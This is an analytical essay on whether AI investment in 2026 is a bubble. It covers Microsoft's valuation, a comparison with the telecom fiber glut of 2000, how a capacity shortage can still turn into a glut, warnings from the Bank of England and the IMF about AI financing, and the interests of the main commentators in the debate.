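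A price reaction measures how much investors changed their expectations. If everyone expects excellent results and the company delivers them, the price should barely move. Excluding one-off items, Microsoft's profit beat the consensus by 23 cents a share, or about $1.7 billion in total. Its market value rose by about $430 billion, some 250 times as much, so nearly all of the rise came from changed expectations for later years.

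A standard formula shows how sensitive a price is to those views:

value of a share = next year's cash per share ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors require a 9% annual return and expect the cash per share to grow 5% a year forever, a share is worth 25 times next year's cash. If they raise their growth forecast to 5.5%, it is worth 28.6 times, or 14% more. A half-point increase in expected growth is therefore enough to produce a jump like Microsoft's, but only if investors expect the faster growth to last forever.

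The July results gave investors some reason to raise their forecasts. Gerut reported that Microsoft predicted Azure would grow about 45% in the next quarter, when analysts had expected 41%, and that it added 10 million Copilot seats, when investors had expected about 6 million. Investors had also been unusually gloomy. The shares had fallen almost 30% from their October 2025 high of $555, and even at $449 they were 19% below that high.

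The jump in the share price is good evidence that the results surprised people, but it doesn't help much in judging whether there is a bubble, because good results also raise share prices during bubbles.

### How much growth the price requires

Microsoft earned $17.95 a share in fiscal 2026, or about $16.95 without its gains on OpenAI and Anthropic. At $449, its shares cost about 26 times the lower figure. At the end of 1999, near the peak of the dot-com bubble, they cost about 75 times the previous year's profit.

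These multiples are easier to judge as growth rates. Suppose an investor wants to earn 8% a year for ten years, ignores dividends, and expects the shares to sell for 18 times profit at the end. A $449 share then has to reach about $970, which requires profit of about $54 a share. Profit per share would have to grow about 12% a year, to 3.2 times its present level.

| | End of 1999 | July 30, 2026 |
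|---|---|---|
| Price divided by a year's profit | About 75 | About 26 |
| Profit growth needed for ten years | About 25% a year | About 12% a year |

From fiscal 2000 to fiscal 2010, Microsoft's profit per share grew about 9% a year, and by fiscal 2016 its annual revenue had nearly quadrupled. Its shares did not pass their 1999 high until October 2016. People who bought at the top were right that the company would do well, but they waited almost 17 years to get their money back, not counting dividends.

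By this test, Microsoft's share price in July 2026 was demanding, but far less so than in 1999. Profit per share excluding the two stakes grew about 20% in fiscal 2026, though only 14% in the last quarter. But few companies of Microsoft's size have kept up 12% growth for a decade, and shorter chip lifetimes would make it harder.

Anthropic is a better place than Microsoft to look for inflated prices. Its valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion between April and June 2026, SiliconANGLE reported. Its later growth implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in those months, so the $900 billion valuation was about 19 times a year's sales at that pace. That could still prove cheap if sales keep growing by almost half every quarter, but it leaves much less room for disappointing results than Microsoft's price does.

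Official bodies have raised concerns about the market as a whole. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that share prices had risen faster than expected earnings and that the largest companies made up more of the market than in the dot-com period, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). Two months later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) described US valuations as close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble.

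The best reply is that profits have since caught up. In October 2026 the IMF judged that the profits of companies at the center of the AI boom had eased the pressure on valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). In 2000, by contrast, many of the most expensive internet companies had no profits.

But some of those profits come from the AI spending itself. Nvidia's revenue passed $100 billion in one quarter in 2026, and much of that was capital expenditure by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. If those companies cut their orders, Nvidia's profits would fall at once, and shares that looked reasonably priced against last year's profits would turn out to have been expensive. A low multiple is therefore more reassuring for a company that sells AI services than for one that sells the equipment.

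### Why the November fall does not prove a bubble

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, reached a record on October 6, 2026, when those companies were worth about $70 trillion. Over the next six weeks it fell more than 11%, a loss of about $8 trillion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* that it recovered about $3 trillion on November 23.

Stock prices fell for several reasons at once, some of which had little to do with returns on AI. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, attributed the fall to the Democrats' large gains in the US midterm elections, which investors thought could slow data center construction. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street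 reeling* (2026) also reported that the losses centered on companies tied to that construction.

Limits on building data centers should have reassured investors if their main fear was a glut, because owners of existing sites could then charge more. The fall instead showed how much the share prices of many AI companies depend on continued construction, which is a real weakness but a different one from having too many data centers.

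Nvidia's shares lost 23% in the week to November 20, although its results had beaten expectations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. The shares jumped 33% when the board reinstated him on November 23, more than recovering the loss, though demand for Nvidia's chips cannot have changed that much over a weekend.

Interest rates can also change share prices a lot. In the formula above, raising the required return from 9% to 9.5% cuts the value of a share from 25 times next year's cash to 22.2 times, a fall of 11%. That is about as much as the S&P 500 lost, and it could happen without any change in the outlook for AI. Government bond yields rose in 2026, and by December 1 traders put the chance of a US interest rate rise that month at nearly 90%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

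The claim that AI spending is a bubble is a claim about later earnings, so it should be tested against them. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after 1999, which seemed to vindicate people who had called the price absurd, but the company's profits eventually justified the old price many times over. A recovery in share prices proves as little as a crash, since it may not last. On December 4, after several better days, the S&P 500 fell 1.4%, to 7,301.65, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026).

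Large falls still do damage, and more people are exposed than in 2000. The ten largest companies make up 40% of the S&P 500, compared with about 27% in 2000, and eight of the ten are technology companies. Someone who bought an S&P 500 index fund to spread their risk has put much of their money into AI.

### The comparison with telecoms

The usual precedent for overbuilding is the US telecoms industry around 2000. Phone companies and new competitors laid millions of miles of fiber-optic cable to carry internet traffic. Customers were using 5% of it or less, according to estimates made in 2001 and 2002. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed, and many builders, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt.

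The builders correctly expected internet use to grow quickly, but they overestimated the rate. Executives at WorldCom and elsewhere claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.6-fold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, measured the traffic and found that it was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and eightfold at the measured rate.

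The telecom figures in this table are approximate. The AI figures are based on the companies' plans for 2026 and their results for July to September.

| | US telecoms, 2000 | Large AI spenders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the year | $120 billion | $730 billion |
| Compared with the US economy | 1.2% | A little over 2% |
| Investment as a share of revenue | 41% | 49% at Microsoft, 54% at Meta |
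| Growth in related revenue | 9% | 56% for Azure, AWS and Google Cloud |
| Use of capacity | 5% or less of fiber | Suppliers report shortages |

The AI boom is more extreme in size than the telecoms boom, even allowing for the part of the $730 billion that the companies spend outside the United States. But it looks much healthier on revenue. Telecoms companies invested as if demand were growing extremely fast, while their sales grew about 9%. Cloud companies' sales are growing several times faster than that, and growth in audited revenue is far better evidence of demand than an executive's remark about traffic.

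The 5% figure also makes the telecoms boom look more wasteful than it was. Most of the cost of laying a cable is digging the trench, so it made sense to include spare fiber that might not be needed for years. Buying spare GPUs doesn't make sense in the same way, because the chips are the expensive part and they start aging immediately. A much smaller share of idle capacity would therefore ruin the return on a data center.

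Technical progress also contributed to the glut. Engineers learned to send many colors of light down one strand of fiber, each carrying its own signal, so existing cables could carry far more traffic. This capacity arrived at the same time as the capacity from new cables, and traffic could not keep up with both. Microsoft has made similar progress and now gets four times as much Copilot work from the same equipment. So far customers have found uses for the extra capacity.

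### Whether a shortage rules out a glut

Companies that reject the comparison with telecoms point out that their capacity is sold out. Microsoft and Amazon report more demand than they can supply, and Azure grows when Microsoft finds extra capacity, which supports this. Some customers, including Anthropic, have also signed contracts to pay whether or not they use the machines.

A glut can still follow, because new capacity takes years to arrive. Suppose customers want 100 units of computing and suppliers have only 80. Demand grows 25% a year, so in two years customers will want 156 units, and suppliers need to add 76. Each of four suppliers expects to win 40% of that new business, because each thinks its own product is the best. Together they build 160% of what the market needs, or 122 units. Capacity reaches 202 units, and 23% of it stands idle, although every supplier was sold out when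 it ordered and forecast demand perfectly. (The numbers are invented.)

A shortage can also make demand look larger than it is. Customers who expect to wait may place the same order with several suppliers and keep whichever arrives first. Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the internet, struggled to fill its orders in 2000. In the spring of 2001 customers cancelled orders, and Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of excess inventory.

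Binding contracts are the best answer to this objection, because a customer who must pay has a reason not to order twice. They are also an improvement on 2000, when many companies laid fiber before they had customers for it. But a contract is worth only what the customer can pay, and much of Microsoft's backlog depends on OpenAI.

On the evidence available in late 2026, AI computing is probably not overbuilt yet. The test that matters is whether there will be enough demand for the capacity now under construction, much of which will open in 2027 and 2028. Falling rental prices for older chips should be the earliest warning of a glut, because customers who can easily get new machines will stop paying high prices for old ones.

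### How a useful technology can still lose money

A technology can be useful without being very profitable for the companies that build it, because competition can pass nearly all of the benefit to customers. AI is useful, and by 2026 it was writing much of the software at the leading AI companies. People often cite this usefulness to answer the bubble claim, but it doesn't show that the spending will be profitable.

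Suppose a data center costs $50 million a year to own and run, and its services save customers $100 million a year. If the owner has no competitors, it can charge $80 million and both sides gain. If three other companies open similar data centers nearby, they may bid the price down to $40 million. Customers would then gain $60 million a year and the owner would lose $10 million. The technology would be as useful as before, and the site would still leave the economy as a whole $50 million a year better off.

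Much of this happened with fiber. The original investors paid for the network, but other people profited from it. New owners bought the cables cheaply, and the cables later carried the video and online services of the 2010s.

An AI glut would leave less behind than the fiber glut did. Most of Microsoft's capital expenditure goes on chips and similar equipment, which will be of little use by the mid-2030s. The buildings and power connections are the closest equivalent to the fiber cables. But an AI glut would probably clear faster, since old chips go out of use within a few years, while unused fiber can keep prices low for decades.

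Customers won't pay more for AI than it is worth to them. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, that is worth about $210 billion a year. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet need between $194 billion and $290 billion of extra annual revenue to justify their 2026 spending alone. If Acemoglu is right, US customers would have to pay these companies about all they gain from AI.

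That estimate now looks too low. Acemoglu made it before AI agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, and it leaves out new products and customers outside the United States. Even if the true figure is five times higher, the companies must capture at least about a fifth of the benefit to pay for one year's spending. They must do this while competing with each other and with cheap models that anyone can download.

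### What officials say about the financing

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If chipmakers and data center operators were included, the total would exceed the borrowing of some large governments, including Britain's.

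Bonds are the smaller part of the risk. The Bank of England estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have more than $4 trillion in total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). This is not an estimate of losses. Microsoft's long-term debt, purchase and construction commitments, and leases not yet begun came to about $600 billion in June, or roughly 15% of the total.

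The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 circular deals since 2023, in which companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. More than two thirds of the money was debt, and a company that misses a debt payment can be forced into bankruptcy, whereas shareholders in a struggling company can wait for a recovery.

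Some of the debt is owed by separate companies, each set up to own a single data center. In October 2025, for example, Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a $27 billion joint venture to build a site in Louisiana. Meta rents the site on leases that initially run for only four years, with options to extend, and has promised to cover part of any fall in the site's value if Meta leaves early. A reader who checks only Meta's borrowing will miss this debt because the venture owes it.

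Neither institution predicts a crash. In the IMF's adverse scenario, the world's banks remain resilient overall, but banks with 22% of global banking assets would fall below their required capital, up from 18% a year earlier. That scenario describes a general financial shock, so the 22% is not an estimate of the effects of an AI crash.

### How losses would spread

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a data center borrows $8.5 billion, adds $1.5 billion of shareholders' money, and rents the site to an AI developer, which then runs out of money.

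1. The owner finds a new tenant, but at a lower rent, and the site is now worth $7 billion instead of $10 billion.
2. The shareholders lose their whole $1.5 billion, and the lenders lose another $1.5 billion.
3. If a large cloud company guaranteed the rent, it takes some of the loss instead, probably when its own sales are disappointing.
4. Some of the lenders are private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and often borrow from banks themselves. Their investors, including insurers and pension funds, ask for their money back.
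5. The funds cannot sell their loans quickly, so they limit withdrawals and make fewer new loans, including to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

The fifth step has already happened on a small scale. Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR all limited withdrawals from private credit funds because investors feared borrowers would default, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. The IMF thought the effect on the financial system could be contained.

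A fall in AI shares can also spread to other markets. Hedge funds, which often invest with borrowed money, may have to repay their lenders when AI shares fall, and they raise the cash by selling whatever they can. The Bank of England found that these sales made the recent falls worse. It warned that in a more severe shock, funds could also sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for governments.

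Those who think the danger is overstated can point to November. Shareholders lost about $8 trillion in six weeks, yet the Bank described spillovers to other markets as limited. The largest builders are also far stronger financially than the telecoms companies of 2000. Every year, Microsoft's operations bring in more than four times its long-term debt.

But November was a test for shareholders but not for lenders, because no major AI company or data center owner had stopped paying its debts. The largest companies' financial strength also protects the rest of the system only where their guarantees apply. A small data center operator with one tenant and a large loan could fail while Microsoft reported another good quarter.

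The evidence for fragile financing is therefore stronger than the evidence for overbuilding, though it mostly concerns AI developers and smaller builders. Financing is also more fragile when lenders can't tell which borrowers depend on OpenAI or Anthropic, because bad news about either company then gives them a reason to stop lending to everyone.

### Who holds which position

Most of the people in this debate gain something if others believe them.

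| Who | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and IMF | Financing could spread losses widely | They take the blame for a crisis they miss, and little for an unnecessary warning |
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | Gains in productivity will be small | Has a published estimate to defend |
| Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo | Investors have too much in US shares | Apollo sells private credit, which competes with shares |
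| Michael Burry, investor | Companies understate the cost of chips | Disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir in late 2025 |
| Stefan Slowinski, analyst at BNP Paribas | Microsoft's sales will outgrow its spending | Banks earn fees when large companies issue bonds |
| Satya Nadella and Amy Hood, Microsoft | Demand is real, and spending can slow if it fades | They chose the strategy and own Microsoft shares |
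| Andy Jassy, Amazon | AWS can reach $1 trillion of annual revenue | Needs investors to accept negative cash flow |

Slowinski's interest is a reason to check the argument rather than reject it, and the argument is easy to check. In July, Gerut reported that Slowinski thought Microsoft was on its way to an "equilibrium state" in which revenue would grow faster than capital expenditure. By October, revenue was growing 19% and capital expenditure 30%, even though new lease accounting had lowered the capital expenditure figure. The prediction had not come true by then, but it may still, because Azure alone was growing 48%, faster than capital expenditure.

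Slok's point about concentration also holds regardless of what Apollo sells. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported from one of Slok's notes that the United States makes up three quarters of the value of shares in developed countries. But that figure measures investors' exposure to one country, and it could be just as high if every share were fairly priced.

Remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve more attention. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", while insisting that the technology was extremely important. This was awkward to admit because OpenAI depends on those investors. But the remark could also help OpenAI, because a company that has already raised a great deal of money benefits if investors become more cautious about its smaller rivals.
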